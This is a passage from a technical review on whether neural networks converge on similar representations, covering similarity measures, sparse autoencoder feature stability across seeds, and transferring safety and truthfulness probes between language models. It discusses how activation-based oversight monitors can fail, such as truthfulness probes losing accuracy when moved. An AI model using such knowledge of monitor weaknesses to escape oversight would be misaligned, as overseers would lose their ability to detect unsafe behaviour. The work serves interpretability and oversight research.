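Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs, with k = 10. Models that did well on more of the 19 test tasks agreed with one another more than weaker models did. However, 61 of the 78 were ResNets, many of them trained on synthetic images, so the weaker models may have disagreed partly because of unusual training data.

Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score, because nobody knew which layers should correspond. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with image models, but no pair of models scored above 0.16. The paper left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Huh and colleagues had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between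 models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because CKA also depends on how far apart a model places unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

Successful merges of independently trained networks have also been cited as evidence of convergence. This evidence is weaker now that very wide networks have been merged successfully without sharing units.

### Correcting for chance

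A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated models would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models get higher scores by chance. With n inputs and d units per layer, the CKA of two unrelated sets of activations grows roughly in proportion to d/n, which reached 8 in the Wikipedia comparison. Width does not affect the chance level of neighbour overlap, which is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here. Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers also raises the chance scores of deeper models, because they have more pairs.

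Their correction pairs each picture with a random caption and repeats the whole procedure many times, including the search over layers. If τ is the level that only 5% of these shuffled scores exceed, a real score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model, then measured how closely each score followed the language model's ability.

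| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Even among close neighbours, the distances between inputs differed from model to model.

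*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) objects that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer and is highest where activations vary in many directions. The threshold for a search over layers is set by the layer with the highest chance level, even if the best real score comes from another layer. For example, a small model with a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30 has a calibrated score of 0.29. A larger model with a best score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40 has a calibrated score of 0.25, so it looks less similar despite its higher raw score.

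For four families of language models, the table shows the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over 17 image models.

| Family | Parameters | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues used only the middle layer or only the last layer, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that whether the overall layout converges remains an open question.

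That seems right, but the trends are fragile, even the one in neighbour overlap that remains after correction for chance. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three models each. The usual procedure also clips extreme activation values. Omitting that step is reasonable, but it changed the middle-layer trend for BLOOMZ from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

### How much agreement each measure requires

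Shi and colleagues trace much of the dispute to researchers testing for different degrees of agreement. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. The main ones, from strongest to weakest, are:

- the same distances between all inputs
- the same distances up to a common scale, which is enough for a CKA of 1
- the same order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the farthest
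- the same ranking of the other inputs as seen from each input
- the same k nearest neighbours.

Some criteria can't be ranked against each other. For example, two models can agree on the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs but disagree on each input's ten nearest neighbours, or the reverse. The criteria therefore form a branching order, called a lattice. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from near the bottom of this order, although the hypothesis, taken literally, is about the top.

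The lattice suggests a way to reconcile the results. If one model's distances were the squares of another's, the order of the distances and all the neighbours would match, but CKA would fall. Shi and colleagues checked whether image and language models differ in this way. In the typical pair, allowing any order-preserving stretch of the distances, instead of only a straight-line fit, explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. So these models arrange the data differently in a way that rescaling the distances doesn't explain.

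Neighbour overlap also becomes a stricter test as the collection of inputs grows. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, an image model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million pairs, and the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 neighbours. The overlap stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection, which suggests that the two models share broad categories but not finer detail.

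Overlap fell much less between models of the same kind. Pairs of language models and pairs of image models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In a separate test, Shi and colleagues used up to 16,384 pictures and captions. Each doubling of the collection cut the overlap by about 33% between image and language models and about 14% between image models. It cut the overlap by less than 1% between 410-million-parameter Pythia models with different random seeds. This last result is more relevant to moving oversight tools between language models than the collapse in overlap between image and language models is.

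It is less certain that agreement grows with ability. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models and found that recent models with better scores in science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic no longer agreed more with image models. The old trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. In the collection of a million pairs, the trend disappeared at k = 10, even among the older models, but returned when k was 1% of the collection.

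### What decides whether separate runs agree

Shi and colleagues also trained thousands of very simple models for which they could prove what to expect. One was a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it using only linear functions. As in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, an invertible map can change the hidden layer without changing the output. With plain gradient descent, more data did not make the runs agree. None of the 48 pairs at each sample size matched on neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerances, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, which favours small weights, pairs reliably agreed on all three measures from 4,096 examples on.

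In a second simple model, the runs had different training objectives. With about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs of runs ranked all distances among eight test inputs in exactly the same order, but the distances themselves still differed, as the theory predicted.

Both predictions were less accurate for ordinary image networks. Networks with different objectives disagreed even on neighbours after 500,000 images. Networks with the same objective agreed on neighbours at 250,000 images without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. The simple models show that the training method can matter more than the amount of data, but they don't reliably predict what real networks will share.

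### Untrained models can score higher

Shuffling the inputs shows what score unrelated activations would get, but not how much of a real score comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Untrained versions of the models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while the trained versions had 0.612. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 against 0.435.

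A network with random weights still combines the words of a question, so questions with similar wording probably get similar activations in all such networks. Shuffling can't correct for this, because the untrained networks do respond alike to the same questions. A raw CKA of 0.8 between two trained models is therefore not evidence by itself that they learned the same thing.

The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that training makes models represent data less alike. Usama and Chang did not calibrate CKA against chance, and language models of this size typically have thousands of units per layer, far more than the number of questions. They also report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers of trained models, which is above the average for untrained ones, so the result could depend on which layers are compared.

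They also concluded that models represent inputs similarly but reasoning differently. They divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. But all the activations came from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Late layers prepare the next token, and the models have different token vocabularies, so some of the drop in CKA may be unrelated to reasoning. The low figure is also hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the paper reports for deep layers.

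Surprisingly, models' representations were more similar on questions that most models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), so high similarity need not mean that models have found the truth. In mathematics the order reversed, with 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they note that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

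### From a similarity score to a usable tool

A similarity score supports only the first steps of the argument that an oversight tool built for one model will work on a similar model.

| Premise | How it can fail | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The similarity comes from what the models learned | Width, searches over layers or similar wording can raise the score | Shuffled inputs and untrained models |
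| A simple map turns one model's activations into the other's | Neighbours can match when no such map exists | Fitting a map and measuring its error on new inputs |
| The map preserves the property that the tool reads | The property may account for little of the variation | Moving a probe and checking its answers |
| Both models use the property in the same way | A model may contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour | Moving a direction or activations and checking the behaviour |
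| The match holds on the inputs that matter | The test inputs may be too ordinary | Repeating the tests on unusual inputs |

Each item in the table of animals, vehicles and fruit has the same nearest neighbours in models A and B, but no linear map turns A's positions into B's. The argument can therefore fail at the step that requires such a map.

Two models can also have a high CKA when one lacks a property that the other represents. Suppose one model's activations vary in two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 1. A second model shares the first direction but has unrelated noise of the same size in place of the second. The CKA between them is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. If the missing direction is the one that distinguishes true statements from false ones, the second model doesn't represent that distinction, despite the high score.

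Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related problem from the philosophy of mind. Dogs may usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light may sometimes cause it too. Jerry Fodor asked what makes such a state represent dogs rather than "dogs, or horses in poor light." One influential answer is how the rest of the system uses it. Similarity scores compare how activations vary across inputs and leave out how the model uses them, so Landau and Keren argue that these scores can't establish what two models represent, let alone that both represent reality.

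Usama and Chang tried to test directly whether models use the information that a probe can read from them. A probe that predicted whether a model would answer correctly was 66% accurate when applied to other models, barely above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe read changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a larger one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can contain information about whether its answer is likely to be right without using it to choose the answer.

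Similarity scores and fitted maps can therefore show that two models have related geometry. To show that the models share a particular property, or use it in the same way, researchers must move something from one model to the other and measure the effect. These tests also need controls, because stitching can succeed between networks that share very little, and a map between language models that fits the activations better can transfer a probe less well.

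### The case that the shared part is linear

In response to the negative results, defenders of convergence can fairly point out that the large drop in neighbour overlap occurs between images and text, which contain different information, and that language models' representations are much more similar to one another. Two models could also detect the same attributes even if they arrange the data differently overall.

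In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) develop this second idea. In their account, every attribute has a direction in each model, and a model represents an object as a weighted sum of the directions for the object's attributes, plus noise. An object has the same attributes in all models, but the directions, weights and noise differ between models.

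Suppose each model has perpendicular directions for "brown", "animal" and "furniture", and all the weights in the first model are 1. A brown dog then has a similarity of 2 with a brown horse and 1 with a brown sofa. If a second model doubles the weight of "brown", the similarities become 5 and 4. The horse is still closer to the dog than the sofa is, but the ratio between the two similarities has changed. This would explain why models can agree on neighbours and disagree on the overall layout.

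They tested the account on 30 sets of representations from image models, language models and models trained on both images and text. For each set, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for these features than for the raw activations, especially between images and text. Subtracting each model's average activation raised the overlap for every pair. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Their disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if it came from having too few training examples. Some of the remaining difference between models may therefore be noise that more training data would reduce.

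This supports a shared linear part better than raw similarity scores do, but the evidence has gaps. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. The main tests counted ten neighbours among 1,000 images, and according to Koepke and colleagues' results, overlap at that scale mostly reflects broad categories. The few pairs for which sparse features lowered the overlap were mostly models of the same kind, which is the comparison that matters for transferring a tool between language models.

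## Individual units and sparse features compared across training runs

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share attributes but arrange their data differently. If they are right, the shared attributes should be visible in the networks' individual parts. Researchers have looked for them in single units and in the features that sparse autoencoders extract.

### Units that recur

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues paired units between separately trained networks, years before anyone used such pairs for merging. They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and the copies' accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

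| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Some units had almost perfect counterparts, but most units in the later layers had none, even by this lenient standard. A unit without a counterpart may still correspond to a combination of units, as Horoi and colleagues later found in ResNets. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2 gave fairly accurate predictions. They concluded that small groups of units span the same subspace in both networks but divide it up differently. The predictions for layers 3 to 5 were poor even without the penalty, which they could not explain, so this evidence covers only the first two layers.

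Single units, usually called neurons in feed-forward layers, recur even less often in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens of text in GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For each neuron, they took its best correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its best correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's neurons. If the models shared only the geometry of their activations, and not individual neurons, the rotated neurons would match as well as the real ones. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model and 4.2% of those in the small model.

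These recurring neurons fire rarely and usually have a clear meaning, such as "the previous token contains a comma" or "this is a medical text". *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they emerge early in training, that over 80% of them still recur at later stages, and that removing them significantly raises the loss. Even so, a list of one model's labelled neurons would be almost useless for another model.

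### How a feature dictionary works

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label in the first place. A sparse autoencoder tries to replace them with features that each have one meaning. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + z1 d1 + z2 d2 + z3 d3 + …

where each d is a direction of length 1, each z is a number that is never negative, and b is a constant. The directions make up the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than x has entries. An encoder computes each z by comparing x with a trained direction of its own. In the common TopK design, the encoder keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts both sets of directions to make the reconstruction as close to x as possible. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

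The features have no fixed order, so they must be matched before two dictionaries can be compared, much as units are matched before merging. The usual method finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity between directions, and counts a pair as shared if its cosine is at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 or less, but the directions in a pair at the threshold are about 45 degrees apart.

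### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Even among nine dictionaries for that layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions, so they were not simply noise.

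Both dictionaries in each pair describe the same activations of the same model, so their disagreement comes from the autoencoder and is not direct evidence about whether two models differ. It does limit what later comparisons can show, because dictionaries trained on two models with identical internals would also disagree this much.

Agreement between features can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind researchers that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why an earlier study matched features so successfully between neighbouring layers, much as a shared starting point makes networks easier to merge.

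### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Two dictionaries can describe the same part of activation space without sharing any features. Suppose one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Each set contains three perpendicular unit vectors, and both span the same three-dimensional space. But the cosine between a direction from one set and a direction from the other is always ⅔ or −⅓, so no pair reaches 0.7. If the data don't favour either set, which one an autoencoder learns depends on chance.

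Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of this in real dictionaries. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Around 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Llama, probably partly because these dictionaries were an eighth of the size and partly because the researchers compared only the directions d, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder's directions to match.

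The main directions spanned by the unstable features of one dictionary also accurately described the unstable features of another. However, the effective dimension of this subspace is about 60% of the layer's width, and two unrelated subspaces of that size would also overlap considerably. An artificial dataset with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane gives cleaner support. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

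Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the resulting features were stable, which suggests that stability reflects something the model has learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a convincing label is not evidence that a feature is real.

### The most important features can be the least stable

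In GPT-2, the unstable features seemed to matter little. They mostly responded to fragments of words, and deleting them did less damage than deleting stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features with the largest effect on a model's loss were less likely than others to reappear in another dictionary. They ranked features by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 features reappeared, compared with 47% to 63% of all features.

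The cause is a few extremely large activations, which can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so an autoencoder can build this direction from many different sets of partly aligned features whose other components cancel. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the output, which makes the feature look important. They make up only about 1% of a dictionary, which may be why Gerasimov and colleagues did not see the effect when they deleted random samples of features. But anyone who ranks features by this damage to decide which to label would start with the ones least likely to reappear in another training run.

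### Raising and predicting agreement

Better training can make dictionaries from different runs agree more. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) increased agreement by penalising large weights in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. The table compares their method with others, but its rows use different criteria for agreement, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

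| Change to training | Agreement before | Agreement after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise large weights (Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia-70M) | Under 2% of live features | About 35% | About 90% of features stop working |
| Replace TopK with a penalty on activations (Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2) | 52% of features stable | 81% | Explained variance falls from 89% to 83% |
| Add a penalty on activations to TopK (Delisle and Tan, GPT-2) | 6% of the top 50 | 95% | Almost none |
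| Remove the dominant direction, then add it back after reconstruction (Delisle and Tan, affected models) | 4% to 40% of the top 50 | 73% to 99.5% | None in reconstruction |

The weight penalty's result is less impressive in absolute terms. In one setting, live features fell from 16,384 to 1,699, while the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size for comparison. Removing the dominant direction makes the top features reproducible, but the sharing rate for the whole dictionary stays between 44% and 68%.

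Researchers can also predict from a single dictionary which features will reappear in another. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a simple classifier on six statistics from one Pythia-70M dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a classifier that used only firing frequency. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although the researchers had expected the reverse.

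The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it scored 77% after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model and 41%, worse than chance, without rescaling. It predicts whether a feature will reappear in another dictionary for the same model, not whether another model has that feature.

### Features that copy neurons

The difference between these questions is clearest for transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that imitates a feed-forward layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with similar input and output directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds on a late layer of Gemma 3 4B.

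| Features in each transcoder | Shared between seeds | Shared and close to a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

At most dictionary sizes, more than half of the shared features were copies of neurons. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of shared features. In one TopK transcoder, the features that did not copy neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions (median cosine 0.48), which helps explain why they depend on the seed.

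These features are stable because both transcoders can copy the same neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few percent of neurons recur across separately trained models. A transcoder's most reproducible features could therefore be among the hardest to find in another model. No experiment here tests this directly, and it may not apply to dictionaries for the residual stream, which has no neurons to copy.

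### What counts as the same feature

A feature has a direction and a pattern of activation, and two features can match in one but not the other. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that features from two dictionaries can have identical directions but never fire on the same input, or fire identically but have perpendicular directions, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

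One common cause is splitting. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for a topic, while another has four features with the same direction, each covering a quarter of the cases. Each of the four has a cosine of 1 with the single feature, but its activation pattern has a similarity of only √¼ = 0.5. One-to-one pairing would leave three of the four unmatched.

Suvorikova and colleagues instead allow a feature to correspond to several others in different proportions. In a tiny story-writing model, they took one feature for words such as "mom" and "dad" and assigned almost 99% of its activity to a single feature in another dictionary. That activity made up only 55% of the second feature's total, so a label for the first feature would describe about half of what the second one does.

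Overseers who want to change a model's behaviour need matched features to have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its match from another dictionary for the same model, and compared the changes in the output. The match passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the original change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

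A formula for the same error at the layer where the removal takes place shows why a cosine of 0.7 is too lenient for this purpose:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the activation patterns, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The best possible r is cρ, which gives an error of 1 − (cρ)². If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, twice the limit, even when the two features fire in exactly the same pattern. A pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. When Karl Li used this error to predict which pairs would pass at the output, he was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in his main test.

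A cosine of 0.7 is a better guide to whether two features respond to the same text. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90 in two of their three settings.

### Dictionaries from different models

Researchers usually match features between two separately trained models by how they activate on the same text, because the models' directions are not directly comparable. A mismatch can then have three causes.

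| Source | How it produces a mismatch | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The models | One model lacks the feature or uses it on different inputs | Compare the result with two dictionaries for the same model |
| The dictionary method | Different seeds, sizes or sparsity rules select different features | Train several dictionaries per model, or one for all models |
| The matching rule | The rule overlooks split features or accepts loose matches | Use several rules and compare the effects of removing features |

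Suppose two dictionaries for model A share 40% of their features, and a dictionary for A shares 30% with one for model B under the same matching rule. Most of the 70% mismatch between A and B would then have occurred even if the models were identical.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) compares a transformer with Mamba, a language model that has no attention layers, using dictionaries that differ in size relative to the layers they describe. Dictionary size alone changes which features appear, so the comparison does not separate its effect from that of architecture. The paper acknowledges this problem but argues that the features' structure still reflects the architecture. A comparison with equal dictionary sizes and several seeds would be more convincing.

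*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the dictionary method. It uses four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one numbered list of features. During training, the models process the same text and jointly determine which features to activate, except that half the time a single model determines them. The loss also rewards reconstructing one model's activations from another model's feature values.

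The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries. When each model chose features by itself, the correlation between models was 1.8 times as high as for separate dictionaries matched afterwards. The models were the same in both cases, so much of the mismatch between the separate dictionaries must have come from how the researchers built and matched them.

This shows that simple encoders can find closely related signals in all four models with little loss in reconstruction quality, which would be hard if the models had little in common. It doesn't prove that the models naturally use the same features, because training rewarded agreement between the encoders. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, mapping several models into a common space and then training one dictionary there. For a typical feature among the 590 it examines, 57% of the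 inputs that most activate the feature in either model do so in both.

### Reusing a labelled list

A label belongs to one feature in one dictionary. If a team trains a new dictionary on a new model and matches it to the old one, it will probably lose many labels even if the two models are very similar, because training a second dictionary on the old model would have lost many too. The team also can't treat a missing label as evidence that the new model lacks the feature, because a dictionary trained with another seed might have found it.

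Keeping the old dictionary and attaching the new model to it avoids much of this loss. Ognev and colleagues froze their shared features and trained only an encoder and decoder for each new model. For Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture differs from that of the original four models, the frozen features explained 97% as much variance as the model's own dictionary. A later section covers a simpler method, which reuses a dictionary through a linear map.

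The labels carried over only in part. Only 30% of the shared features had an automatic description that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for clarity in some model, and these descriptions averaged 0.89 across all four models. How well a description fitted the texts that activated a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models, but how well it fitted the feature's effect on the output correlated at only about 0.4. A label that is good enough for reading a new model may therefore be wrong about what happens when someone changes the feature, so the team would have to test that effect in the new model.

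## Moving probes from one language model to another

A probe should be easier to move than a feature dictionary, because only one direction needs a counterpart in the new model. But if a company uses a probe to detect unsafe prompts and then replaces the underlying model, the probe's weights won't work on the new model, whose activations have different axes and often a different number of entries. The company can run its labelled prompts through the new model and train another probe. Or it can run unlabelled anchor texts through both models, fit a map between their activations, and use that map to transfer the old probe.

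Retraining the probe takes little work if the company still has the labelled prompts, and Alpman and Altun recommend doing so in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026). Moving the probe makes sense if the company has deleted the prompts, can't use them for privacy reasons, or got the probe from a firm that doesn't share its data.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic already runs monitors in production that read its models' activations, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team wants better monitors because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

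### A map from 600 sentences

Alpman and Altun used six chat models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, giving 30 ordered source-target pairs. Their anchor texts were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They recorded each model's activations at the last token, 60% of the way through its layers, subtracted the average, and fitted a Procrustes map R from source to target. If w is the probe's direction in the source model, Rw is its direction in the target. The activations have 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, depending on the model, but those from the 600 sentences span at most 599 dimensions, and the map discards any part of the probe outside that span.

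They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, so they compared how far the moved probe and the target's own probe rose above 0.5. If the target's own probe scores 0.90 and the moved one 0.86, the moved probe keeps 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the above-chance performance. The table gives medians for the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models.

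| Test | What the probe separates | Target's own probe | Moved probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| XSTest | Unsafe prompts and safe ones that contain alarming words | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| MATH-500 | Hard and easy mathematics problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| TruthfulQA | True and false statements | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

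The 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo gave similar shares, from 87% to 99%. Truthfulness transferred worst, and it is probably the property overseers care about most. The moved truthfulness probe kept only 74% when compared with the best kind of probe trained directly on the target. It kept 59% at the middle layer instead of the 60% mark, even by the more lenient comparison.

Two further results suggest that the models share something beyond what each pair has in common. Alpman and Altun moved probes through an intermediate model, using separate anchor texts for each step. The typical chain kept at least 96% of what a direct move achieved, although the worst kept only 47%. They also averaged the probes moved from all the models outside the target's family. On the three tests where a sizable gap remained, averaging closed 38% to 46% of it, as one would expect if each source contributed a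 common direction plus its own errors.

The common direction can be far from the one the target's own probe finds. On MATH-500, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13, so they were more than 80 degrees apart. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two classes, so a moved probe that works shows only that its direction is one of them.

### Why the simplest probe moves best

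The probes in the table are mean-difference probes, which take the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. The usual alternative, logistic regression, is fitted to classify the training examples as well as possible, so it gives more weight to directions along which the examples vary little, where even a small gap between the classes is informative.

Suppose two perpendicular directions in the source model distinguish the classes. Along the first, the class averages are 1 apart and the variance within each class is 1. Along the second, the averages are 0.1 apart and the variance is 0.01. A mean-difference probe weights the directions 1 and 0.1. A probe that divides each gap by the variance, as logistic regression roughly does, weights them 1 and 10. Now suppose the target model shares the first direction, but its second direction contains only noise with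 the same variance. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC would be as follows.

| Probe | On the source | On the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gap divided by variance | 0.84 | 0.69 |

Real models seem to behave like this. In all 120 combinations of a model pair and a test, high-variance directions agreed better between the models than low-variance directions did. After being moved, logistic probes scored lower than mean-difference probes on XSTest (0.91 versus 0.97) and MATH-500 (0.70 versus 0.78), and slightly lower on TruthfulQA. The two kinds tied on hh-rlhf.

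More training data can make a probe transfer worse. Alpman and Altun trained truthfulness probes similar to those in the second row of the table. When they increased the number of training examples from 30 to 300, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on the model the probes were trained on but fell from 0.72 to 0.62 on other models. A team that picks the probe with the best score on its current model may therefore pick one that works poorly on its next model.

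### Closer fits and worse transfers

A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect, so more flexible maps fit the anchor texts better. Alpman and Altun tested several of these flexible maps, with up to 20,000 anchors. The table gives averages over the four tests at 20,000 anchors. The second column compares predicted and actual activations on new anchor texts.

| Map | Fit to new anchors (cosine) | AUROC of moved probes | Cosine with the target's own probe |
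|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.647 | 0.891 | 0.434 |
| Ridge regression, an unrestricted linear map | 0.802 | 0.871 | 0.086 |
| Procrustes plus a small neural network | 0.758 | 0.877 | 0.125 |
| A small neural network alone | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.065 |
| Kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear map | 0.805 | 0.875 | 0.141 |

Every alternative fitted better and transferred worse. The loss in AUROC is modest, but the moved directions are much further from the target's own.

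Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, so it multiplies each direction by roughly v/(v + λ), where v is the direction's variance in the anchor texts and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, a direction with variance 100 keeps 91% of its size and a direction with variance 1 keeps 9%. Shrinking the second direction hardly affects the fit, because it accounts for only 1% of the variance, but it can make a probe less accurate. If a probe weights both directions equally, and the classes in the labelled texts are one standard deviation apart along each, the shrunken probe almost ignores the second direction and its AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.78, whereas a rotation would keep both directions at full size.

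In the real anchor activations, the top quarter of directions accounted for 97.3% of the variance, but 19.6% of the truthfulness probe's squared weight and 39.6% of the mathematics probe's were outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter. A map's fit to neutral text is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular probe will work, as is an overall similarity score.

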